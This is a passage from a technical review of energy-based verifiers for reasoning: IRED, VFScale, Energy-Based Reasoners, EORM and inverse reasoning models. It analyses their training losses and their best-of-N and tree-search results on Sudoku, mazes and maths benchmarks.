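The paper supports this design with an argument about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. The number of violated clauses is an energy that is quick to compute, but finding an assignment with zero violations takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard conjecture. Du and colleagues infer that learning an energy should be easier than learning to produce answers directly. This argument is open to the same objection as the similar one by Gladstone and colleagues, because the energy in the proof comes from the rules, and training may not find it.

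IREM's training only requires the descent to end near the right answer and never compares the energies of two wrong answers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a smooth energy landscape, though their plots for matrix problems showed energy rising with distance from the right answer. They also report that IREM struggles when answers are discrete, as Sudoku digits are.

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) replaced this training with the denoising objective of diffusion models. Its system, IRED, learns ten energy landscapes, one for each noise level. It descends the smoothest landscape first and uses the result as the starting point for the next, sharper one, accepting a step only if it lowers the energy.

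Denoising fits the gradient around the right answer, so it doesn't ensure that the right answer has the lowest energy overall. IRED therefore adds a contrastive loss. It corrupts the right answer to make a negative sample, adds the same noise to both, and computes

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{-E^+}}{e^{-E^+}+e^{-E^-}}=\log\left(1+e^{E^+-E^-}\right),$$

where $E^+$ is the energy of the right answer and $E^-$ that of the corrupted copy. The loss falls as the gap between them widens.

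After training on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, IRED solved 62.1% of a harder set with 17 to 34 given digits, compared with 24.6% for IREM. Of the components tested separately, taking several descent steps on each energy landscape instead of one helped most, raising success from 45.1% to 59.7%. The contrastive loss added only 2.4 points. This loss helped more in planning routes through graphs, raising the share of good first moves on larger graphs from 87.9% to 91.9%.

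These results test how well the energy guides descent, since IRED returns whatever answer descent reaches. But Du and colleagues also report that IRED sometimes gave an invalid Sudoku board lower energy than the true solution. This matters for verification because best-of-N would choose the invalid board over the solution if both were among the candidates.

### Wrong answers in no particular order

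*T-SCEND* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the VFScale paper, trained a model with IRED's objectives on nearly 30,000 small mazes. The model solved every 6×6 maze in the test, 57.8% of 10×10 mazes and 6.3% of 15×15 mazes. Drawing more samples and choosing among them by energy barely helped on the largest mazes.

They blame this partly on the contrastive loss, which compares the solution with one corrupted copy at a time. If the copy's energy is already 5 higher than the solution's, the loss is only 0.007, so the pair barely changes the model during training. The loss never compares two corrupted copies with each other, so a badly corrupted maze path can end up with lower energy than a nearly correct one.

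How the energy function ranks wrong answers matters mainly when a method improves answers step by step. Denoising works this way, and a deep energy basin around a bad intermediate answer can trap the sampler.

### A line through three energies

VFScale addresses this with a training term called monotonic-regression negative contrastive learning (MRNCL). For each training example, Zhang and colleagues make two corrupted copies of the solution. They draw two random probabilities and scramble each position with the lower probability in one copy and the higher in the other, so the first copy stays closer to the solution. They then add the same noise to the solution and both copies and compute the three energies.

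Let $d_0=0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the squared distances of the solution and the two copies from the solution, and $E_0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ their energies. The main version of MRNCL fits a straight line $\hat E_i=kd_i+b$ through the three points by least squares. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{MRNCL}}=\max(0,\gamma-k)+\sum_{i=0}^{2}(E_i-\hat E_i)^2.$$

The left-hand term penalises any slope $k$ below a chosen minimum $\gamma$, and the sum penalises energies that lie off the line.

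For example, suppose one copy of a Sudoku solution has one wrong cell and another has three, and each wrong cell adds 2 to the squared distance. The distances for the solution and the two copies are then 0, 2 and 6. If their energies are 1, 5 and 3, the solution has the lowest energy, but the copy with three wrong cells has lower energy than the copy with one. The fitted line has a slope of 0.21, so with $\gamma=1$ the slope penalty is 0.79. The squared errors add 7.14, for a total of 7.93. The contrastive loss is small, at 0.02 for the first copy and 0.13 for the second. Energies of 1, 3 and 7 would reduce the MRNCL loss to zero.

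The slope in this example is positive even though the two copies are in the wrong order, so the slope penalty alone can't enforce the order. Most of the correction comes from the squared errors.

MRNCL pushes the energy toward a straight line in squared distance from the solution, which is nearly what perfect denoising training would produce. For a problem with one solution, the perfectly learned energy derived earlier grows in proportion to squared distance, with slope $\alpha_t^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$. Adding noise to the candidates also adds a random term that averages to zero. MRNCL thus trains the network toward the right kind of energy landscape far from the solution, in regions that denoising at low noise rarely reaches. At high noise the correct slope is close to zero, so a fixed minimum slope may conflict with the denoising objective.

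Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of relating energy to distance. The table shows success on 15×15 mazes with best-of-N for models trained without VFScale's other new training term.

| Training | One sample | Best of 11 | Best of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| Straight line | 28.1% | 46.9% | 58.6% |
| Order only | 18.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Fixed line | 31.3% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
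| Quadratic curve | 35.2% | 36.7% | 38.3% |

The order-only version rewards a correct ranking without requiring a particular shape, and it scored within one point of the linear version. The order of the wrong answers therefore seems to matter more than the linear shape. The quadratic version gave the best single samples, but its energy was almost useless for choosing among them, so single-sample success seems to be a poor guide to whether the same model can verify its answers.

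The kind of corruption used to make negative samples also matters. When Gaussian noise replaced scrambled positions, a single sample did slightly better (31.3%), but the best of 81 reached only 41.4%. Scrambling turns a path or grid into another discrete arrangement, so its negative samples probably resemble real mistakes more closely than noisy solutions do.

### Making low energy easy to reach

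VFScale's other new term deals with what Zhang and colleagues call adversarial sampling: contrastive training can produce an energy landscape in which the sampler gets stuck. If $q_t$ is the distribution of the model's samples at denoising step $t$, the term is

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim q_t}\big[E_{\bar\theta}(y,t)\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim q_t}\big[\log q_t(y)\big].$$

The bar on $\theta$ means that training holds this energy's parameters fixed and changes only the sampling process. The left-hand expectation pushes samples towards low energy, and the right-hand one keeps them diverse by rewarding high entropy. Adding $\log Z$, which doesn't depend on the samples, turns the sum into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the sampler's distribution is from the one the energy defines.

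Computing the KL term requires differentiating through the denoising process, which raised memory use in maze training from 3.4 to 21.2 gigabytes. The term also contains no information about correctness. If the energy has a false basin, a sampler that follows the energy more closely will find that basin more often, so the other terms must put the basins in the right places.

### What each term added

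The table shows the two terms separately and together, using best-of-161 for 15×15 mazes and best-of-321 for the harder Sudoku set. Selection is based on the energy in every case.

| Training | Maze, one sample | Maze, best of 161 | Sudoku, one sample | Sudoku, best of 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 28.1% |
| With KL only | 25.0% | 60.9% | 11.7% | 41.4% |
| With MRNCL only | 28.1% | 62.5% | 15.6% | 30.5% |
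| With both | 26.6% | 70.3% | 7.0% | 39.1% |

On mazes, either term alone gave most of the improvement. On Sudoku, MRNCL alone raised best-of-321 success by only 2.4 points, and adding it to the KL term slightly lowered success. Ordering wrong answers better seems to have helped little on Sudoku. Full training also made single Sudoku samples worse, and in their ICLR slides Zhang and colleagues describe this decline as a tradeoff sometimes made for better results with many samples.

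The Sudoku baseline is surprisingly weak. It uses IRED's training method and the same two datasets, but with one sample per puzzle, it solved only 8.6% of the harder puzzles, whereas IRED reported 62.1%. Different inference settings or measures of success could explain some of the gap. VFScale counts a puzzle as solved only if every missing digit is right, and the same baseline got 66.5% of individual entries right. Either way, the Sudoku results do not establish that VFScale improves on IRED's published performance.

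### Better candidates or a better verifier?

Both new terms change the network that generates the candidates as well as the energy that ranks them. Oracle selection helps separate the two effects. Oracle selection from the original model's samples solved 17.2% of the mazes at N = 161 and 29.7% of the Sudoku puzzles at N = 321.

With a single sample as the random-choice baseline, selecting by the original energy closed 43% of the gap to oracle selection on mazes and 93% on Sudoku. On Sudoku, energy and oracle selection had identical success rates at every smaller N tested, from 11 to 161. The original energy was already an almost perfect selector on Sudoku, and the model failed because it rarely produced a correct solution.

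This explains why MRNCL helped so little on Sudoku. No verifier choosing among the original candidates could have solved more than 29.7% of the puzzles, so at least 9.4 of the 10.9 points gained from full training required better candidates. By the same reasoning, at least 53 of the 59 points gained on mazes did too.

The energy was still very useful for selecting among the new maze candidates. Selecting by energy solved 70.3% of the mazes, while a verifier with no information would have stayed at about 26.6% however many samples it had. Even if oracle selection would have solved every maze, the energy closed about 60% of the gap between uninformed and oracle selection.

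Zhang and colleagues' oracle results for the model with the KL term alone allow a more exact comparison. On mazes, the oracle reached 74.2% and selecting by energy reached 60.9%, closing 73% of the gap. This share stayed between 70% and 76% for every N from 11 to 161, so a larger pool did not noticeably weaken the verifier. On Sudoku, selecting by energy closed 97% of the gap. This model did not use MRNCL, so good selection does not always require a loss that explicitly orders wrong answers.

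The original model's 43% on mazes is much less reliable. It comes from 128 mazes. A single sample solved 8 of them, energy selection solved 14, and oracle selection solved 22. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the energy test with ten random seeds, up to N = 81. At N = 81, success averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 10.2% in the main results is about seven standard deviations higher, which suggests that the experiments differed in more than the seed. If the ten-seed average is right, choosing by the original energy was no better than taking one sample.

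### A classifier that could not tell good from better

A fairer test of verification holds the candidates fixed and changes only the verifier. Zhang and colleagues did this by comparing selection by the energy with selection by the separate maze classifier mentioned earlier, using the same samples from the fully trained model. The classifier predicts what share of a solution's elements are correct, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the truth.

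| Verifier | N = 1 | N = 11 | N = 21 | N = 41 | N = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own energy | 26.6% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| Outside classifier | 26.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 34.4% | 32.0% |

The classifier added at most nine points, and its success declined slightly as the pool grew.

A classifier whose scores have a 0.99 correlation with true accuracy can still choose poorly among similar candidates. Errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points would give a correlation of 0.99 over solutions with accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but only 0.35 over similar candidates whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The actual classifier did worse than that, with a Kendall's tau of −0.10 on the finished candidates, so it probably also made larger or more systematic errors on the diffusion model's mistakes than on its own test data.

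Sharing parameters with the generator did not stop the energy from working as a verifier here. But the comparison includes only one classifier, which was trained to predict accuracy rather than success. A classifier trained on the model's own near misses, with labels showing which paths were legal, might have performed much better.

### How well the order matches distance

On 15×15 mazes, adding MRNCL alone raised performance-energy consistency, the share of correctly ordered pairs, from about 73% to 84%, according to the slides by Zhang and colleagues. If there are no ties, this means Kendall's tau rose from about 0.46 to 0.68.

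Consistency can be a poor guide to whether energy selection helps. The original energy's 73% consistency is well above chance, yet the same kind of model gained nothing from energy selection in the ten-seed test. Almost all of that model's candidates were wrong, so nearly every pair compared two wrong answers.

The MRNCL loss makes energy rise with distance from the solution, which is almost exactly what consistency measures. Consistency still tests generalisation, because the mazes are larger than those in training and the model generates the candidates itself. But the success rates are better evidence that the new order is useful.

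Using distance from the recorded solution does less harm here than it might elsewhere. The maze generator uses depth-first search, which normally leaves only one route between any two cells, so a correct but unrecorded route is unlikely. Distance can still misjudge failures, because a path with one missing cell is very close to the solution but fails to solve the maze, just like a path down the wrong corridor.

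The final paper also reports Kendall's tau at each of the ten denoising steps, where step 0 is the finished answer and step 9 the noisiest. Zhang and colleagues compare the fully trained energy with one trained without MRNCL and with the outside classifier.

| Denoising step | Full training | Without MRNCL | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
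| 7 | 0.45 | 0.23 | −0.36 |
| 8 | −0.16 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −0.31 | 0.37 | −0.27 |

MRNCL roughly doubles tau on finished answers. At the two noisiest steps, however, the fully trained energy ranks candidates in reverse, while the energy trained without MRNCL ranks them better than at any other step. Someone who evaluated the energy only at step 9 would conclude that VFScale's training had made the verifier worse. Part of the reason may be that a fixed minimum slope conflicts with the nearly flat landscape at high noise, but no experiment isolates this effect.

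The levels in this table do not match the consistency results. A tau of 0.48 is equivalent to a consistency of 74%, which is the original model's level in the consistency test. That test compares the original model with MRNCL alone, while the tau test uses the full training. Both tests show a gain of 11 or 12 percentage points in correctly ordered pairs, so the improvement is more believable than either absolute level.

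The T-SCEND version of the paper gives another reason for caution. It reported maze consistencies of 31% for the original model and 50% with MRNCL at N = 161, alongside the same best-of-N success rates as the final version. If there were no ties, 31% would mean that the worse of two candidates usually had the lower energy, and 50% would mean that the improved energy ranked them no better than chance. The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the rise in success from 28.1% to 62.5% when the improved energy was used to choose solutions. The final version's consistency figures are more plausible, and the calculation probably changed between versions.

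### Why a right-or-wrong oracle guided the search badly

Best-of-N uses most of its computation to finish candidates it then discards. VFScale's hybrid tree search uses the energy before the answers are finished. It partly denoises N samples, keeps the one with the lowest energy, and explores different ways to continue it. To rate a branch, the search quickly completes one answer from it and takes the negative of that answer's energy as the reward. It averages these rewards over many trials, follows the branch with the highest average, and repeats the process at each remaining step.

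With the fully trained model, this search solved 88.3% of the 15×15 mazes at N = 161 and 43.0% of the harder Sudoku puzzles at N = 321. Best-of-N reached 70.3% and 39.1% with the same number of network evaluations. The original model gained little from the search and solved only 12.5% of the mazes.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the energy in the maze search with two ground-truth oracles. One rewarded only a completely correct path, while the other rewarded closeness to the known solution.

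| Guide for the search | N = 11 | N = 21 | N = 41 | N = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned energy | 64.1% | 72.7% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Right-or-wrong oracle | 54.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Distance oracle | 63.3% | 72.7% | 77.3% | 83.6% |

A learned energy could beat the ground truth by 15 points because the guide determines which candidates the search produces, and oracle selection is unbeatable only when the candidates are fixed. Suppose a search tries ten branches and every quick completion is wrong. The right-or-wrong oracle gives them all zero, so the search must continue at random, even if one completion has a single error and another has twenty. An energy that tracks distance from the correct solution can steer the search towards the completion with one error.

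The order of wrong answers matters here, and this result makes a stronger case for MRNCL than best-of-N does. The energy did about as well as the distance oracle, differing by two mazes out of 128 at N = 81. This is probably because the search averages many ratings and so can work with a rough order, beyond which better ratings add little. Zhang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the energy is a nearly perfect guide, but a tau of 0.48 is far from perfect ordering.

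The tree search's success also depends on when it starts. In a separate test, starting at step 3 or 4 solved 79.7% of the mazes, while starting at step 9 solved 44.5%, less than the 65.6% solved by best-of-N alone. The reversed order at the noisiest steps fits this result but can't fully explain it, because starting at step 6 or 7 solved only 49.2%, even though tau was 0.40 or higher at those steps. An early start commits the search to one sample before much of its path has taken shape, which reduces diversity even if the energy ranks the samples fairly well.

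### How precise the results are

The improvement from 10.9% to 70.3% on mazes is far too large to be luck, and the ten-seed test supports it. At N = 81, full training averaged 68.4% with best-of-N and 84.2% with tree search. Smaller differences need more care because, with only about 128 test problems, a lead of one or two points amounts to just one or two problems.

Some results are also inconsistent between tables. Oracle success for the original model on mazes falls from 12.5% at N = 11 to 10.9% at N = 21, which can't happen if the larger pool includes the smaller one, so each N probably used fresh samples. Oracle success on Sudoku at N = 321 is 29.7% in one table and 28.1% in another. With the lower figure, the original energy would have closed the whole gap instead of 93% of it.

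The T-SCEND version has a potentially more important discrepancy in its single-sample success rate on 15×15 mazes. The fully trained model scores 65.6% in the results by maze size but 26.6% in the best-of-N results. The lower figure is much more likely to be right, because single-sample success is between 23% and 31% in several other tests in the paper at the usual settings. If 65.6% were the right baseline, choosing among 161 samples would have added less than five points, and the energy would have contributed little as a verifier.

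Larger tests would be easy to run because the paper lists 975 test mazes of size 15×15. Using all of them would reduce the standard error of a success rate near 50% from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

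## Does training for correctness make the energy reliable?

VFScale trains its energy to rise with distance from the known solution, which is only a stand-in for being wrong. Other systems use correctness more directly. Some adjust the energy until moving downhill on it ends at the right answer. Others label finished answers as right or wrong and lower the energy of the right ones. Of these two methods, only the second compares right answers with wrong ones, as a verifier must, but the first has still produced a solver that gets 99.9% of very hard Sudokus right when it uses energy to choose its answer.

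### Settling on the right answer

The solver is Energy-Based Reasoners, by Chen and colleagues. Its energy rates an internal state $z$, which holds a list of numbers for each cell of the puzzle, and a simple linear layer reads the answer off that state. The system starts from random numbers and repeatedly moves downhill,

$$z\leftarrow z-\alpha\nabla_z E_\theta(z;x),$$

adding some noise before each step and rescaling the state afterwards so that it stays bounded.

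Training runs this descent in rounds of about 20 steps and penalises wrong digits in the answers decoded from the last seven states of each round. The convergence loss then links settling down to being right. Let $r$ be the average relative change in the state per step at the end of a round, and let

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta-r)/\kappa}}.$$

The loss is $-\log p$ if the answer is right and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is wrong. For Sudoku, $\delta=0.25$ and $\kappa=0.05$. If the answer is right, the loss is 3.05 when the state is still changing by 40% per step and 0.05 when it is changing by 10%. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.05 at 40% and 3.05 at 10%.

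Both losses depend on the energy only through its gradient, which determines the states the descent visits. Raising the energy of one isolated basin by a constant would leave both losses unchanged, so this training has the same weakness as score matching. In practice, though, runs that solved the puzzle ended at lower energies than runs that failed. One likely reason is that the failed runs were still descending when they ended.

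Energy must measure more than how settled a run was. If it measured only that, choosing the most settled candidate would work as well as choosing the one with the lowest energy, but Chen and colleagues found that choosing by energy picked the right answer more often and came close to oracle selection. Some runs settle in a basin that decodes to a wrong answer, and the energy carries information about those runs too.

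### Little room for selection

Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles, which Chen and colleagues expanded to about a million with transformations that keep a puzzle valid, such as relabelling the digits. The test set has 422,786 puzzles, and a solution counts only if all 81 cells are right. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for different amounts of descent and numbers of candidates.

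| Rounds of descent | One sample | Lowest energy of 3 | Lowest energy of 5 | Lowest energy of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 96.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 32 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The headline result is the rise from 99.4% to 99.9% after 64 rounds. A single sample fails on only about 2,500 puzzles at that point, so even a perfect verifier could add no more than 0.6 points. The top row is a better test of the energy because it leaves eight points to gain. Choosing among five candidates there closed at least 89% of the gap between one sample and oracle selection. (The true share may be higher, since oracle selection might not reach 100%.)

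Eight samples of 8 rounds each take the same computation as one sample of 64 rounds, and did slightly better (99.57% against 99.41%). So choosing by energy helped at least as much as running the descent for longer.

The comparison doesn't include a majority vote over the same samples. A Sudoku grid can be wrong in so many ways that two identical grids among five are probably both right, so a vote might have done nearly as well as the learned energy. A program that checks the rules would do better than either.

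Selection helped much less on mazes. On Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells, accuracy rose from 87.4% with one sample to 88.3% with the lowest-energy sample of five. The benchmark accepts only one shortest path per maze, even where several are equally short. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest path, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 94.8%, so more than half of the single-sample failures under the benchmark's scoring were correct paths. The remaining gain is about seven mazes, which is about how much accuracy varied between training runs. Because the oracle comparison covers only Sudoku, it isn't clear whether the energy ranked the samples badly or the five samples seldom included a correct path after the first had failed.

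### What the labels leave out

An early version of the maze energy was lower for paths with detours. The network computes the energy as a sum with one term per cell, and training had made the terms for path cells negative. If each path cell contributes −0.05, for example, 20 unnecessary cells lower a path's energy by 1. Chen and colleagues fixed this by passing each term through $\log(1+e^{u})$, which is always positive, after which path cells added more energy than open ones. The fix relied on their knowledge that shorter paths are better. Training had not prevented the error, even though every training maze came with a correct shortest path.

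Labels can also be incomplete. In the N-Queens puzzle, queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and a partly filled board often has several solutions. Training towards one recorded solution penalises a run that finds another. On 8×8 boards, single-sample accuracy was 72.2% when training used one solution per board. Chen and colleagues then trained each run towards the closest of several known solutions. Accuracy rose to 90.7% with up to two solutions per board, 98.6% with up to eight, and 100% with all of them.

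Removing the convergence loss had a much larger effect on Sudoku. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 45.3% with one sample, and from 99.8% to 63.1% with the best of five. These figures come from one training run per version, and the full system here is slightly simpler than the 99.4% model. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since without the loss the system has no way to stop once it is right. When they replaced the convergence loss with a separately learned stopping signal, accuracy with one sample recovered to 92.4%.

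The convergence loss clearly improves the solver. It is harder to tell whether the energy also rates candidates more accurately because of it, since removing the loss changes both the candidates and their ratings.

### A check on the next token

Energy-Based Transformers apply training by descent to ordinary text. Gladstone and colleagues assign an energy to a context together with a predicted distribution over the next token. The prediction starts out random, is moved downhill in energy for two or three steps, and is then compared with the actual next token. Training treats that token as the right answer, whatever it is, so the energy is fitted to data, even though the method looks much like the one used for puzzles.

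The model uses the energy as a verifier by making several predictions for each token and keeping the one with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, the exponential of the average energy per token a model assigns to real text. Choosing among five predictions lowered perplexity by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. A 12% reduction means the real next token gets about 0.13 nats less energy on average. They reported perplexity because their models, which had at most 800 million parameters, solved few of the benchmark problems. The result therefore shows that low-energy predictions tend to fit the text better, but not whether low energy identifies correct solutions.

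An experiment on bracket-matching problems shows where the benefit comes from. The figures are reductions in perplexity, so higher is better.

| Version | More descent steps | More steps and lowest-energy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Without noise in the descent | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.5% | 0.2% |

With full training, selection added 11.5 points. Without noise, it added nothing, probably because the predictions were all nearly the same. But the noise-free model was much better than the noisy one when each made a single prediction. Adding noise and then selecting gained only 1.5 points over the noise-free model and took several times the computation.

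In training by descent, Gladstone and colleagues want the energy landscape to be smooth and bowl-shaped around the right answer, so that every starting point leads there. The better this works, the less a verifier is needed. Such a landscape also suits problems with one answer better than problems with many, and they report that their models perform poorly on data with many separate modes, such as images of a given class.

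The energies were also higher for words that are hard to predict, such as "fox", than for easy ones like "the". Comparing energies across words could help determine where a model should use more computation, but it gives little indication of which of two predictions for the same word is better.

### Learning from finished solutions

Training on labelled solutions needs no descent, which makes it easy to use with existing language models. In *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called EORM (Energy Outcome Reward Model) to rank written-out reasoning. Five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote 256 solutions to each training problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. A program labelled each of the roughly 15 million solutions by its final answer. EORM is a two-layer transformer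 that reads a question with a solution and outputs one number, the energy.

If $R$ is the set of right solutions to a question and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|R||W|}\sum_{y\in R}\sum_{y'\in W}\log\left(1+e^{E(y)-E(y')}\right).$$

Each term has the same form as IRED's contrastive loss, but the wrong answers here are mistakes that language models made, whereas IRED creates its wrong answers by corrupting the solution.

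### Is it anything more than a reward model?

An ordinary reward model for language models gives each response a reward $\rho(y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\rho(y)-\rho(y'))}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues show that setting $\rho=-E$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the term in EORM's loss. The energy is a reward with the sign reversed, so calling it an energy instead of a reward changes neither the ranking nor the training.

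The EORM paper lists several real advantages. The model needs no human preferences or labels for individual steps, is smaller than the models it checks, and leaves the generator unchanged. These advantages come from the data and the model's size, so a small reward model trained on right-or-wrong labels would share them all.

The loss does have a useful property, whatever we call its output. Suppose $y$ and $y'$ answer the same question and exactly one of them is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is $y$ are

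$$\frac{p(y\mid\text{right})\,p(y'\mid\text{wrong})}{p(y\mid\text{wrong})\,p(y'\mid\text{right})}.$$

The loss is smallest when $e^{E(y')-E(y)}$ equals these odds for every pair, so the ideal energy is

$$E(y)=-\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{right})}{p(y\mid\text{wrong})}+c(x).$$

This is the ratio discussed earlier, which a likelihood fitted to unlabelled data can't supply. A common mistake no longer gets low energy just for being common. But $e^{-E}$ is now proportional to the odds that the text is right rather than to its probability, so the partition function is no longer needed.

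The constant $c(x)$ can still differ from question to question, so the energies give no threshold for accepting a single answer. A plain classifier trained on the same labels would do better here. Its loss, $\log(1+e^{E})$ for a right solution and $\log(1+e^{-E})$ for a wrong one, changes when a constant is added to $E$. With perfect training, an energy of zero would mean a 50% chance of being right. Jiang and colleagues leave calibration to future work.

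Calling the score an energy matters when a system uses it for more than ranking finished answers, which is all EORM does with it. Energy-Based Reasoners find answers by descending the energy's gradient, which few people do with a reward model.

### When the generator is unfamiliar

A verifier learns to recognise signs of mistakes, and different generators make different mistakes, so it may work less well on a generator it wasn't trained on. A perfect verifier would work equally well for every generator, because whether a solution is right doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Jiang and colleagues tested how well EORM handles an unfamiliar generator by training it on solutions from four of the five models and using it on the fifth. The table compares each generator's accuracy alone with its accuracy when EORM chose among 256 solutions.

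| Generator | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, unfamiliar | GSM8K, familiar | MATH, alone | MATH, unfamiliar | MATH, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 38.5% | 75.6% | 2.5% | 7.8% | 21.8% |
| Mistral | 42.9% | 76.0% | 91.0% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath | 64.2% | 81.6% | 84.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 90.7% | 28.9% | 51.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 89.5% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 63.4% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

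With Llama 2 on GSM8K, the familiar version found a right solution for 75.6% of the problems, so oracle selection must reach at least that. The unfamiliar version found one for only 38.5%. With Llama 3 on GSM8K it gained nothing at all. (The appendix describes this case as a rise from 42.9%, but that is Mistral's starting figure.)

The same thing happened on new kinds of problem. Jiang and colleagues applied EORM, without further training, to two American competitions and to maths questions from the SAT and the Chinese Gaokao exams, with 64 solutions per problem. When the generator was familiar, average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 49.9% for Llama 3 and from 61.1% to 74.3% for Qwen 2.5. When it was unfamiliar, accuracy reached only 40.5% and 64.4%, about a quarter of the gain. So EORM handled new problems reasonably well when the generator was familiar, and much less well when both were new.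 Some of these tests are small. On AIME 2024, Llama 3's rise from 3.3% to 10.0% means three problems out of 30 were solved instead of one.

It is hard to say how much of any of these gains comes from the verifier. Jiang and colleagues present EORM as an alternative to majority vote and say that it matches or exceeds brute-force sampling, but their tables do not give majority-vote accuracy for the same solutions. They mainly compare EORM with language models specially trained in mathematics, which does not test whether it selects answers better than a vote. Voting alone can greatly improve accuracy, and more than doubled it in the earlier example with 32 answers per problem. A vote could easily have raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by more than the two or three points it gained with EORM.

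### Working back from the answer

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* does include majority vote. Its verifier is a second language model that reads a problem $x$ and a proposed answer $A$ and assigns a probability $q$ to the reasoning $C$ that led there. The energy is the average per token,

$$E(x,C,A)=-\frac{1}{|C|+1}\log q(C\mid x,A),$$

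where the extra 1 counts the token that ends the reasoning.

This kind of likelihood measures whether the reasoning fits the answer, and wrong reasoning can fit a wrong answer perfectly. In one problem, firefighters raise \$2,100 of a \$6,300 target in three hours, and the question is how many hours they need in total. In all 32 sampled solutions, correct arithmetic leads to 6, the number of hours remaining, instead of the total, 9.

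Training therefore adds a term that uses the generator's right and wrong solutions. If $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average log-probabilities per token for the right and wrong solutions to a problem, the extra loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1-(\ell_+-\ell_-)\big).$$

This loss compares averages, so it can miss a single wrong solution that scores above a right one. Suppose one right solution has a log-probability of −0.9 per token and three wrong ones have −0.5, −3 and −3. The averages differ by about 1.3 and the loss is zero, even though the wrong solution at −0.5 ranks first. EORM's loss compares every pair, so it would still penalize that ordering.

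The experiments used GSM8K and Countdown, a task that requires combining four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The generator was the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the verifier began as a copy of it. The table covers only problems with both right and wrong solutions among 32 samples, so oracle selection would score 100%.

| Choice among 32 | Countdown accuracy | Countdown gap closed | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap closed |
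|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 0% | 63.8% | 0% |
| Generator's own likelihood | 75.7% | 45% | 63.1% | −2% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 44% | 75.4% | 32% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 70% | 69.9% | 17% |
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 93% | 76.5% | 35% |

On GSM8K, the generator's own likelihood was no better than random choice, and the inverse model closed about a third of the gap. Both energies are likelihoods from nearly identical networks, which suggests that training on correctness made the difference. Receiving the answer first may also have helped, and no experiment separates the two effects.

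The inverse model beat majority vote on GSM8K by only about five problems out of 472, a difference well within chance. But the two methods succeed on different problems. On the 141 problems where most solutions were wrong, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time, twice as often as the vote. It did worse than the vote on the rest, which offset most of that gain.

On Countdown, the energy also worked with a fixed threshold. Accepting the first solution above a set likelihood gave 96.2% accuracy after an average of about four samples, nearly as high as using all 32. The training loss does not guarantee this, because it only compares solutions to the same problem.

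The results on the two tasks probably differ because a Countdown answer is a whole expression, so the verifier can check the arithmetic from the answer alone, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown expression without error. A user with no answer key would need a learned verifier for GSM8K, and there this verifier did no better than a vote.

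## Does a language model's own probability pick out its correct answers?

A language model's own likelihood helped to choose answers on Countdown but not on GSM8K. To look for a general pattern, Zenn and Geiping sampled answers from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, using up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks. These were MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), HumanEval (programming), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exam questions), MMLU (academic subjects) and IFEval (following instructions about a response's form, such as a minimum length). The models included base models, trained only to continue text, and post-trained models, trained further to answer users.

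Zenn and Geiping generated the answers with eight decoding methods, which turn token probabilities into text. Four of them, including low-temperature sampling, adjust the probabilities one token at a time. Two others, beam search and best-of-N ranked by log-probability, aim for the most probable whole answer. The last two sample from a sharpened distribution over whole answers.

### Answers to different questions

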